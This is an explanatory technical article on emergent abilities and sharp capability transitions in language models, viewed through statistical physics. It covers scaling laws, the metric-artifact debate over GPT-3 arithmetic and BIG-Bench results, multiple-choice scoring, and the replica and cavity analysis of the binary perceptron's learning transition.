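# Statistical Physics Accounts of Emergent Abilities and Sharp Capability Transitions

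## What counts as an emergent ability and as a phase transition

In research on neural networks, an emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The term became common after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of tasks on which language models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, then did much better. This pattern resembles a phase transition, an abrupt change such as water freezing. Statistical physics, which derives the behavior of large collections of particles from simple rules for each one, has a well-developed theory of phase transitions. Physicists have applied it to simplified neural networks, where they can calculate where a jump occurs and how steep it is. How much those calculations explain about real language models depends on which quantity jumps and which quantity is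 varied to produce the jump.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine those probabilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

Training starts from random parameters. The model receives a batch of text, and the training program computes the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it 1/100 would have a loss of about 4.6. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the program goes on to the next batch. Pretraining is the long first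 stage of training and uses general text. Researchers measure the total computation it uses, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications.

Pretraining loss falls with scale in a very regular way. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) start from the simplest version of the rule, a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (c/N)^α

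Here c and α are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in parameters would multiply the loss by 0.79. Similar power laws hold for the amount of data and for compute. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws, and according to Wei and colleagues they have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore fit the curve on small models and use it to predict a large model's loss before training it.

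### The 2022 definition

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can change smoothly even when performance on a particular task jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that GPT-3's training loss followed smooth power laws, while scores in arithmetic, reasoning and translation rose abruptly once models passed tens of billions of parameters.

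Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' performance would not have predicted it. On a plot of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

Arithmetic is the best-known example of an emergent ability. The model sees a couple of solved problems in its prompt and must solve a new one without further training. On three-digit addition and subtraction, the GPT-3 family rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. Four- and five-digit problems required 175 billion parameters. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, so most of the gain came above the 13-billion threshold.

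The second example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored no better than chance even at their largest sizes, around 5 × 10^23 FLOPs. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, which showed that the developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from the flat curve.

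These thresholds in parameter count depend on the model family and its training data, much as the freezing point of water depends on how much salt is in it. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suspect that better training data and differences in architecture explain PaLM's advantage.

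### Sharpness and unpredictability

The definition combines two properties, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, call sharpness and unpredictability. They attribute many of the jumps to the choice of scoring metric. A change can have one property without the other. Water freezes sharply, but at a known temperature. A gradual change can also be unexpected. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, lists materials that acquire new properties through a smooth crossover as they cool, and adds that physicists have found most new states of matter by luck.

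Unpredictability matters more than discontinuity for forecasting what the next model will do. Critics of the 2022 paper pointed out that a model with 1,000,001 parameters will hardly be much better than one with 1,000,000, so the curve would look continuous if one trained enough sizes in between. Wei accepts this in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* but thinks it changes little, because scores are flat below the threshold and don't show where they will start to rise. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but Wei thinks other behaviors can't be predicted even from models trained with half. His argument assumes that only the scores are measured. If some other quantity changes below the threshold, forecasters can extrapolate from that too.

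### What physicists mean by a phase transition

According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), the English philosopher George Henry Lewes coined the term "emergent" in 1877. The idea became widely known through the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*, which described a general theory of how a "shift from quantitative to qualitative differentiation takes place" in large collections of particles. Wei and colleagues took their general notion of emergence from a later essay by Jacob Steinhardt that drew on Anderson's. Abruptness was not central to this notion. Fluid dynamics replaces trillions of molecules with a few variables such as pressure and density, and Krakauer and colleagues count this as emergence although it need not involve a sudden change. Berti and colleagues go further and call an abrupt curve neither necessary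 nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. The theory of phase transitions, a narrower subject, deals with abrupt changes.

Take a tray of water in a freezer. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that someone varies. The order parameter is a number that measures how much of the new structure has formed, here the regular arrangement of molecules in ice. The standard textbook case is a magnet, which Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, treats with the Ising model: N atomic spins on a grid, each pointing up (σ = +1) or down (σ = −1) and each tending to line up with its neighbors. The order parameter is the magnetization, the average spin:

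m = (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_N) / N

When heat scrambles the spins, m is close to zero. When they line up, m is close to +1 or −1.

The same magnet shows both main kinds of transition. When it cools slowly through its critical temperature with no outside magnetic field, m rises from zero without a jump, but its slope changes abruptly at the critical point. This is a continuous, or second-order, transition. When the magnet is held at a low temperature and an outside field is swept from slightly negative to slightly positive, the magnetization jumps from a large negative value to a large positive one. This is a first-order transition. The old state can persist past a first-order transition point, as when very pure water stays liquid several degrees below freezing.

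Strictly, neither kind of transition can happen in a finite system. Physicists derive every average property of the magnet from a sum that has a term exp(−energy/temperature) for each arrangement of the spins. A finite sum of smooth positive terms is smooth, and so is its logarithm, so a jump or a break in slope requires infinitely many spins. Kadanoff repeats a story that physicists at a 1937 meeting could not agree on whether the sum could produce a sharp transition at all, and the chairman put the question to a vote.

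A stripped-down magnet makes the rounding easy to compute. Suppose the spins hold each other so tightly that all N always point the same way, and let h be the strength of the outside field in suitable units. Only two arrangements remain, with weights exp(Nh) and exp(−Nh), and the average magnetization is

m = tanh(Nh)

At h = 0.01, a single spin has an average of 0.01, a block of 100 spins has an average of 0.76, and a block of 10,000 has an average indistinguishable from 1. The curve is smooth for every block size N, but its steep part has a width of about 1/N. A glass of water has more than 10^24 molecules, so the rounding is too small to see.

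Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, carries the idea over to neural networks. Near a critical value λ_c of a control parameter λ, the performance A of a system of size s should follow one curve F,

A ≈ F((λ − λ_c) · s^(1/ν))

where the exponent ν sets how fast the transition narrows as s grows. (The block of spins is the case F = tanh, λ_c = 0, ν = 1.) One steep curve at one size therefore proves little. Evidence for a transition comes from several sizes, with curves that steepen around the same point.

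The usual plots of language models cannot provide that evidence, because their horizontal axis is size. In the magnet, size (the number of spins) and the control parameter (temperature) are separate quantities. Solvable models of learning also separate the two, for instance by using the number of training examples per parameter as the control parameter and letting the number of parameters go to infinity. Wei and colleagues use "phase transition" more loosely, to mean a dramatic change that smaller systems gave no reason to expect.

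### Four horizontal axes

Discussions of emergence conflate at least four control parameters: model size, amount of data, training time within one run, and pretraining loss. Most plots in the 2022 paper use compute as the axis, which combines model size and amount of data because it grows roughly with parameters times tokens.

The threshold for an emergent ability depends on whether scale is measured in compute or parameters. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion, but the two used similar training compute because Chinchilla trained on more text. Wei and colleagues list both as rising above chance on large parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, at 5 × 10^23 FLOPs. Their thresholds therefore coincide when measured in compute but differ by a factor of four when measured in parameters.

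Data and training time form a single axis when a model sees each example only once, but separate axes when it trains on the same examples repeatedly. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes a network learning division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network answers its training examples correctly early on, but its accuracy on new examples rises only much later, and fairly suddenly. The network and its dataset stay the same size throughout, so accuracy jumps as a function of training time alone.

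Pretraining loss is an unusual control parameter because it results from the other three and nobody sets it directly. If the loss sits at 4 for 10,000 steps and then drops to 2 within 500, and accuracy on some task rises in proportion to the drop, accuracy jumps when plotted against time but follows a straight line when plotted against loss. A rise can also look sharp against loss but gradual against model size. With α = 0.1 in the scaling law, for example, lowering the loss from 2.5 to 2.4 takes 50% more parameters. Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores against perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and got much the same shape as with compute. They explained that perplexity and compute happened to be correlated in Gopher and Chinchilla, and did not expect this to hold for models of other designs.

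The choice of horizontal axis can make a steady trend look like a sudden jump. Most scaling plots use a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the scale by a constant factor. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) gives the example of accuracy that follows the straight line Y = 25 + 0.3X. Going from X = 1 to 10 adds 2.7 points and going from 10 to 100 adds 27, but the two steps have equal width on a logarithmic axis, so the line seems to lie flat and then rise sharply. Wei replotted the GPT-3 arithmetic scores on a linear axis and found that the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Wei also defends the logarithmic axis as the natural one, since developers scale by factors (PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). Both sides have a point. Continuously stretching the axis preserves a true discontinuity but can change how steep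 a curve looks. Because a finite set of models can show only steepness, the dispute is hard to settle by eye.

### A stricter definition

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, ask for more than a steep curve. They call a capability emergent along some axis if three things hold:

1. Performance improves nonlinearly on a task that requires the capability.
2. Several tasks show such improvement at the same time.
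3. The model acquires a structure that underlies the data and helps it learn the capability, and progress on the capability goes along with the learning of that structure.

Their typical example of a structure is grammar. Once a model has learned it, every task that requires coherent sentences becomes easier. On this view, the structure is what emerges, and scores improve as a result. The third condition in effect requires an order parameter, a measurement of the structure itself.

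The first condition also depends on the choice of axis, since the line Y = 25 + 0.3X is linear in X but nonlinear in log X. The second is more robust, because two curves that turn upward at the same scale still do so however one stretches the axis. Performance on several BIG-Bench tasks rose above chance at around the same model size as performance on arithmetic, but with so few sizes to compare, this means only that the rises fell in the same gap between neighboring model sizes.

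Most of the evidence from 2022 does not show that the third condition is met, because a benchmark score does not identify the structure behind it. Berti and colleagues apply a similar test, taken from Krakauer and colleagues, and find that researchers have yet to check most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue for an internal mechanism. Lubana and colleagues deliberately leave "structure" informal, which gives a researcher studying a real language model some freedom to pick, after the fact, whichever structure fits the curve. A solvable model removes this freedom because the researcher builds the structure into the data and can measure exactly how much of it the network has learned.

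## How a scoring rule can turn smooth progress into a jump

The way a benchmark scores a model's outputs affects the shape of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues based a proposed explanation of emergent abilities on this fact, and it won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that success on each token improves smoothly as models grow, and that many reported jumps come from scoring rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer.

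### From loss to exact match

Their model assumes that the loss per token on some task follows the same kind of power law in model size N as pretraining loss does:

loss(N) = (c/N)^α

The loss is −log p, so undoing the logarithm gives the probability of getting a single token right:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Now suppose that the correct answer is K tokens long. The usual scoring rule, exact match, gives one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. If tokens succeed or fail independently, then

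accuracy(N) = p(N)^K = exp(−K · loss(N))

| Success per token | Loss per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Raising the success rate per token from 0.5 to 0.8 is a large improvement, but it lifts accuracy on 20-token answers only from almost nothing to 1%. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts accuracy from 12% to 82%. Someone who saw only the last column would think that the model acquired the ability somewhere above 0.9, although p does not jump there.

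On a logarithmic size axis, longer answers move this curve to the right without making it steeper. Multiplying K by 4 has the same effect as multiplying c by 4^(1/α), or 16 if α is 0.5. This shift makes longer answers look more emergent because it brings the flat part of the curve into the range of sizes that developers have trained. This differs from a physical phase transition, where the curves steepen around a fixed point, because the threshold here keeps moving as K grows.

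The steepness comes from α. Schaeffer and colleagues motivate the power law with scaling laws, though they don't insist on that exact form, and pretraining loss falls slowly. To reproduce GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition, K · loss must fall from 2.53 to 0.22, a factor of 11, while the model grows by a factor of 13. With an exponent of 0.1, the loss would have fallen by only 23%. So the loss on addition must have dropped far faster than a typical pretraining loss does. That drop may have been smooth, but the scoring rule didn't create the whole rise in accuracy.

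When a model draws each token at random from its own probabilities, its chance of writing a particular answer is exactly the product of the tokens' probabilities, each computed with the correct earlier tokens in place. The calculation also introduces error by using one average p for all tokens and all questions. If a model gets every token right on half of the questions and has p = 0.8 on the other half, its average is 0.9. The table gives 12% for that average on 20-token answers, but the model's actual accuracy is about 51%.

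Schaeffer and colleagues concede that independence is false and defend the formula only as an approximation that gives curves with roughly the right shape. Others have tried to replace it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides tokens into a few key ones, on which the coherence of the whole output depends, and a majority that the model almost always gets right. Accuracy then depends mostly on the number of key tokens, which grows more slowly than the length of the output. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) allows for correlated errors by using the largest error along the output. If errors cluster in a minority of answers, exact match distorts the curve less than in the table, and a jump in accuracy is more likely to reflect a jump in p.

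### Scores of zero

A test with n questions can't register an accuracy between 0 and 1/n. A model that gets each token right with probability p = 0.5 gets one 20-token answer in a million right, and a model with p = 0.7 gets one in about 1,250. Both will very likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, so the test won't show the progress between them. A score of 0 out of 100 is statistically compatible with any p up to about 0.84. The same 100 answers contain 2,000 tokens, so counting correct tokens can reveal much smaller differences.

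Multiple-choice tests can also hide small improvements above chance. On a 100-question test with four options per question, a model that guesses will score 25%, give or take about 4 points, so a true accuracy of 28% looks like guessing.

One remedy is to write more questions. Another, used in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), is to sample answers to the same question until one is correct and estimate the success probability from the number of attempts. The method requires answers that can be checked automatically. It is most useful when success is rare, but detecting a success probability of one in a million takes about a million attempts. The paper did not extend its predictions to models with 10 billion parameters or more.

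### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues drew three predictions from their model:

1. The same outputs should give a smooth curve under a scoring rule that awards partial credit.
2. A larger test set should reveal that small models do better than chance even on exact match.
3. As answers get longer, accuracy should fall roughly geometrically, while the number of wrong tokens should rise roughly in a straight line.

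They tested these on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to the public in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. To give partial credit, they used token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer. If the model makes only replacement errors, the expected distance is K(1 − p). For 20-token answers and the values of p in the table, this gives 10, 4, 2, 1 and 0.2, so the expected distance falls linearly as p rises.

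All three predictions held. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply, while edit distance improved steadily on the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

However, there are only four model sizes, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next. Most of the rise in accuracy falls in that gap, where neither scoring rule has any measurements. Berti and colleagues find the edit-distance curves less regular than Schaeffer and colleagues describe, and note that the claimed match with the mathematical model has no error bounds or statistical test. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the plots of the larger test set, where the step from 10% to 100% is as tall as the step from 0.1% to 1%. This axis is useful for showing that small models beat chance, which was the second prediction, but the rise in accuracy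 is still large even though the axis compresses it.

A more basic objection is that edit distance ignores the place value of digits. In an example from Lubana and colleagues, the correct answer to a sum is 21. The outputs 22 and 11 get the same score because each needs one replacement, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. In an example from Berti and colleagues, a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is one edit away but wrong by 7,000. Other continuous scores, such as relative error, avoid this problem by giving the leading digits more weight. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) reports relative error alongside exact match and edit similarity.

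Edit distance is a reasonable estimate of how often single tokens are right, which is its role in the mathematical model, and this objection doesn't affect that use because place value is irrelevant to it. But edit distance is a poor measure of the ability to add, because a model can get partial credit without being able to carry. For example, it can learn that two four-digit numbers sum to a number with four or five digits, and guess the first digit. The steady curve shows that the smaller models were learning something, but this may not have been addition.

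Edit distance also has problems outside arithmetic. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) examines a BIG-Bench task in which the model must unscramble words. Exact match rose suddenly with compute, whereas edit distance improved at first and then levelled off. Above roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, models scored about the same on easy, medium and hard questions. Edit distance correlated only weakly with exact match, so even someone who could extrapolate it perfectly would struggle to predict when models would start getting whole words right.

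### Jumps across BIG-Bench and in vision networks

Most other model families with reported emergent abilities were closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if a jump belongs to the model and the task, it should appear under any sensible metric. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they computed an emergence score from the performances y₁, y₂, … of successively larger models:

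emergence score = ± (max y − min y) / √median((yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The emergence score is positive if the best performance comes from a larger model than the worst, and it is high when the total change is much larger than a typical step from one model size to the next. Of 39 metrics, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. The emergent abilities that Jason Wei annotated by hand involved only 4 metrics, and more than 92% of those abilities were measured with one of two: exact match, or multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

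Berti and colleagues point out that the emergence score can be low even when a jump is obvious on a plot. In their example, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps between them are 5, 10 and 70 points, and dividing the total range of 85 by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of 8.5. According to Berti and colleagues, the meta-analysis required a score above 100. With the same range, the median step would have to be smaller than 0.85 points. They suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also count, but their own example falls below that range too.

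The hand annotations don't depend on the threshold and give nearly the same small set of metrics, so that part of the result is fairly solid. The 92% figure is harder to interpret, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will fall under them whatever their cause. Rescoring the same outputs is a better test, and Schaeffer and colleagues could do this for Google's LaMDA. They replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). LaMDA's jumps disappeared, but by Berti and colleagues' count the comparison covered only three tasks, and one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump under the original metric.

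In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, on natural images. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers scored the networks by the share of test images with an error below a cutoff, the score rose sharply at a certain size for some cutoffs. They got similar curves from transformers that classified handwritten characters and convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits, by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

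The autoencoder example follows a general formula, which Zhao writes as A = P(Z > τ). Here A is the success rate, Z is a quantity that changes gradually with scale, and τ is the threshold for success. Windows on Theory compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. If the heights of the athlete's jumps have a standard deviation of 5 centimeters, raising the average from 90 to 110 centimeters raises the success rate from 2% to 98%.

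The vision experiments prove that a score can jump without a sudden change in the model. They can't show that any particular jump in a language model arose this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out emergent abilities. Wu and Lo found that performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rises sharply on continuous scores. A smooth score doesn't show that the model learned smoothly either, because an average over many skills can look smooth even if the model acquires each one suddenly.

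### Probability on the wrong options

In the 2023 account, a better metric makes progress both smooth and predictable. Later work on multiple-choice tests separates the two. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a multiple-choice score from beginning to end, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For a single question, it goes like this:

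1. Take the log-probability of the correct option, computed over everything the model could have written.
2. Exponentiate it to get an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options on offer, so that the options' shares add up to 1.
4. Give one point if the correct option has the largest share.

At each stage the researchers measured how closely the result correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. Exponentiating doesn't change the order of the models, so it left the rank correlations unchanged. After the division, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and converting to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

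The division does so much damage because it makes the score depend on the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.001 to 0.004 and the probability of one tempting wrong option from 0.0005 to 0.006, while the others stay negligible. The correct option is now four times as likely, but its share has dropped from 67% to 40%, so the model gets the question wrong. This can happen because larger models tend to put more probability on both right and wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

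If a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a 40% share of the probability, its answer is marked right when the remaining 60% is spread evenly over the other options and wrong when it all sits on one of them. Only a share above 50% guarantees a point, and only a share below 25% rules one out. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these effects, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the outcome without changing the total on wrong options.

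The Brier score, which had smoothed LaMDA's curves in the 2023 paper, did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A continuous score can therefore still be hard to predict from compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. They did not test whether such trends would forecast a larger model's score, and their models had at most 13 billion parameters.

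### When only the whole answer counts

Partial credit may be informative without measuring what users need. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, neither is any use. A computer program that fails because of one wrong character is no use either. In these cases exact match is the right measure of usefulness, and the model's usefulness really does jump, even if its success per token improves smoothly.

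Wei agrees that a smooth substitute metric would be valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing score, but in 2023 had seen no substantial evidence that one could. In the 2022 experiments, the loss on a task often improved while accuracy was still at chance, but Wei and colleagues had not been able to use this to predict where accuracy would rise. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the mirage paper doesn't explain which metrics will show a jump, or when, so to that extent the abilities remain unpredictable. Researchers have made some progress since. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, a 2025 study of 25 pretraining datasets, in which scores based on probabilities made MMLU and several other benchmarks more than 80% predictable from experiments that used 0.01% of the target compute.

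Researchers can compute the probability a model assigns to the known answers on those benchmarks, but long tasks are harder to measure this way. Windows on Theory notes that a chain of reasoning succeeds only if nearly every step does, so its success rate behaves like p^K, where p is the chance of getting a step right and K is the number of steps. But the steps may be unknown until some model has completed the task. Without knowing them, researchers can't measure p in smaller models, and a precise forecast of the next model's loss may not reveal which new tasks it will solve.

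## Jumps with more data: the perceptron solved by replica and cavity methods

Some networks learn suddenly no matter how one scores them. The oldest case that physicists have solved is the perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, with every weight either +1 or −1. As the number of training examples grows, its typical error on new inputs falls gradually to about 26%, then drops to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight.

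### Teacher, student and overlap

A perceptron with N weights w₁, …, w_N takes in N numbers x₁, …, x_N and gives one of two answers:

answer = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N)

To calculate how well it can learn, physicists use a teacher-student model, which Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, work through in full. A teacher perceptron with random weights t₁, …, t_N of ±1 labels P random inputs. A student perceptron of the same kind must recover the rule from the inputs and labels alone. The control parameter is the number of examples per weight, α = P/N. P and N both go to infinity while α stays fixed. The order parameter is the overlap between student and teacher:

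R = (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w_N t_N) / N

If half of the student's weights are right, R is 0. If all of them are right, R is 1.

The overlap fixes the error on new inputs. Each perceptron splits the space of inputs along a flat boundary at right angles to its weight vector. Student and teacher disagree only on inputs that fall between the two boundaries, and if the angle between the weight vectors is θ, these make up a share θ/π of all directions. Since R = cos θ,

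generalization error = arccos(R) / π

Baldassi (2012), in *Generalization learning in a perceptron with binary synapses*, derives the same formula for inputs of ±1. The error is 50% at R = 0 and 14% at R = 0.9. It falls steeply near R = 1, so a student with one weight in a thousand wrong still misclassifies 2% of new inputs.

### Counting the students that fit

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner introduced the approach behind these calculations in the late 1980s. It counts the students (settings of the weights) that fit all the examples, regardless of the training algorithm. This number, Z, starts at 2^N, and each new example eliminates some students. If nearly all the remaining students have the same overlap R with the teacher, a randomly chosen one has an error of arccos(R)/π.

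A rough version of the count needs only a few lines. Before any examples arrive, the number of students with overlap R is about exp(N·s(R)), where

s(R) = −((1 + R)/2) ln((1 + R)/2) − ((1 − R)/2) ln((1 − R)/2)

Each of them agrees with the teacher on a random example with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π. After αN examples, the average number left is therefore exp(N·S(R)), with

S(R) = s(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)

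| Overlap R | Error | S at α = 1.0 | S at α = 1.3 | S at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.000 | −0.208 | −0.347 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.157 | 0.035 | −0.046 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.131 | 0.043 | −0.015 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0.044 | −0.003 | −0.034 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | −0.015 | −0.028 | −0.038 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of students that fit the data is exponentially large where S is positive and almost certainly zero where S is negative. Each column has two maxima. One is at an intermediate overlap, where many students fit the data but only partly match the teacher, and the other is at R = 1, where the only student is identical to the teacher. No student fits the data in the dip between them.

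The dip explains why learning has to be sudden. Suppose a student differs from the teacher in a small fraction δ of its N weights. The exponent that counts such students is roughly δ ln(1/δ) per weight, but their error is about 2√δ/π, which is much larger when δ is small. At one example per weight and δ = 0.001, the average number of such students remaining is exp(−0.012N), or about e^−124 for 10,000 weights. The examples eliminate near-perfect students while many less accurate ones remain, so the typical student can't approach the teacher gradually.

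As α grows, the intermediate maximum falls. In this rough count it reaches zero at α = 1.448, after which only the teacher is left. This value is a safe upper limit on the transition, because Lyuu and Rivin proved in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that above 1.44797 the expected number of wrong students that fit the examples shrinks to zero as N grows. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, had earlier proved perfect generalization from 2.0821 examples per weight.

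The true transition comes sooner because rare datasets can inflate the average count. Suppose a fraction e^(−0.01N) of possible datasets leave e^(0.03N) wrong students each, and the rest leave none. The average is then e^(0.02N), which is enormous when N is large, even though almost every dataset leaves no wrong students. The relevant quantity is therefore the typical value of Z. Z behaves like a product of many random factors, so its logarithm behaves like a sum, and a sum of many terms stays close to its average. This makes the typical Z equal to exp(average of ln Z).

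### The replica calculation

Averaging a logarithm over random data is hard, but averaging a whole-number power is much easier. For small n, Z^n = exp(n ln Z) ≈ 1 + n ln Z, which gives the identity behind the replica method:

average of ln Z = limit as n → 0 of (average of Z^n − 1) / n

Lucibello and Malatesta carry it out in four steps.

1. **Copy and average.** For a whole number n, Z^n counts groups of n students, called replicas, that all fit the same examples. For any one dataset the replicas are independent, but averaging over the data they share ties them together.
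2. **Introduce order parameters.** After the average, the weights matter only through the overlap q_ab between each pair of replicas and the overlap R_a of each replica with the teacher.
3. **Find the saddle point.** The average of Z^n is now an integral of exp(N × a function of the overlaps). When N is large, the stationary point that dominates this function gives practically the whole integral. A sum over 2^N students has become a search over a few numbers.
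4. **Assume replica symmetry.** Every pair of replicas gets the same overlap q, and every replica gets the same overlap R with the teacher. This yields a formula in which n can go to zero, although n began as a whole number.

One more simplification follows from the set-up. The student has the same form as the teacher and the same possible weights, so among the students that fit, the teacher is statistically just another random pick. Two random students must then overlap with each other as much as either does with the teacher, and q = R. What remains is a pair of saddle-point equations for R and an auxiliary quantity R̂, which measures how strongly the examples together push each weight toward the teacher's value:

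R = E[tanh(R̂ + z√R̂)]

R̂ = α / (π√(1 − R²)) · E[1 / H(z√(R/(1 + R)))]

Here E is an average over a standard Gaussian number z, and H(x) is the probability that such a number exceeds x.

R = 1 always solves these equations. For small α there is also a solution with R below 1. Its entropy is the logarithm of the number of students it describes, divided by N. This entropy starts at ln 2 and falls as examples are added. While it is positive, these students vastly outnumber the teacher, so the examples can't identify the teacher. The entropy reaches zero at α ≈ 1.245, where R ≈ 0.69 and the error is 26%. Above this α the best state is R = 1, so the order parameter jumps from 0.69 to 1 in a first-order transition.

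From α ≈ 1.245 to α ≈ 1.492, the solution with poor overlap remains a local maximum of the entropy, and so a metastable state. Györgyi found the jump in 1990. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung also found it that year, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, and described the metastable state that coexists with perfect generalization. *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) reproduces both thresholds, and *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) puts them at 1.249 and 1.493.

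The figure of 1.49 may be inaccurate because it assumes replica symmetry. Between the two thresholds, the entropy of the poor solution is negative. The logarithm of a count of students can't be negative, so no student in that solution fits every training example. The metastable states must consist of students that misclassify some examples, and for these the assumption is doubtful. Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, relaxed it by one step, which lets replicas fall into groups, and found that the metastable state lasted until 1.67.

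Replica symmetry fails in a closely related problem, where the labels are random instead of coming from a teacher. The replica-symmetric solution gives a limit of 4/π ≈ 1.27 on the number of labels per weight that a binary perceptron can memorize. That is impossible, because N weights of ±1 hold only N bits. In 1989 Krauth and Mézard instead put the limit at 0.833, where the entropy reaches zero. According to Lucibello and Malatesta, mathematicians proved this value only in 2024.

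### The cavity argument and message passing

The cavity method gives the same equations without taking the number of copies to zero. It starts with all the students that fit the data using N weights and adds one more weight, w₀. The new weight changes each weighted sum by an amount of order 1/√N, so each example only slightly shifts the odds between w₀ = +1 and w₀ = −1. The total effect, h, is the sum of a huge number of small, nearly independent contributions, so it is Gaussian, with mean R̂t₀ and variance R̂, where t₀ is the teacher's value of the same weight. The average of w₀ over the students that fit is tanh(h), and averaging its product with t₀ gives the first saddle-point equation. Adding one more example instead of one more weight gives the second.

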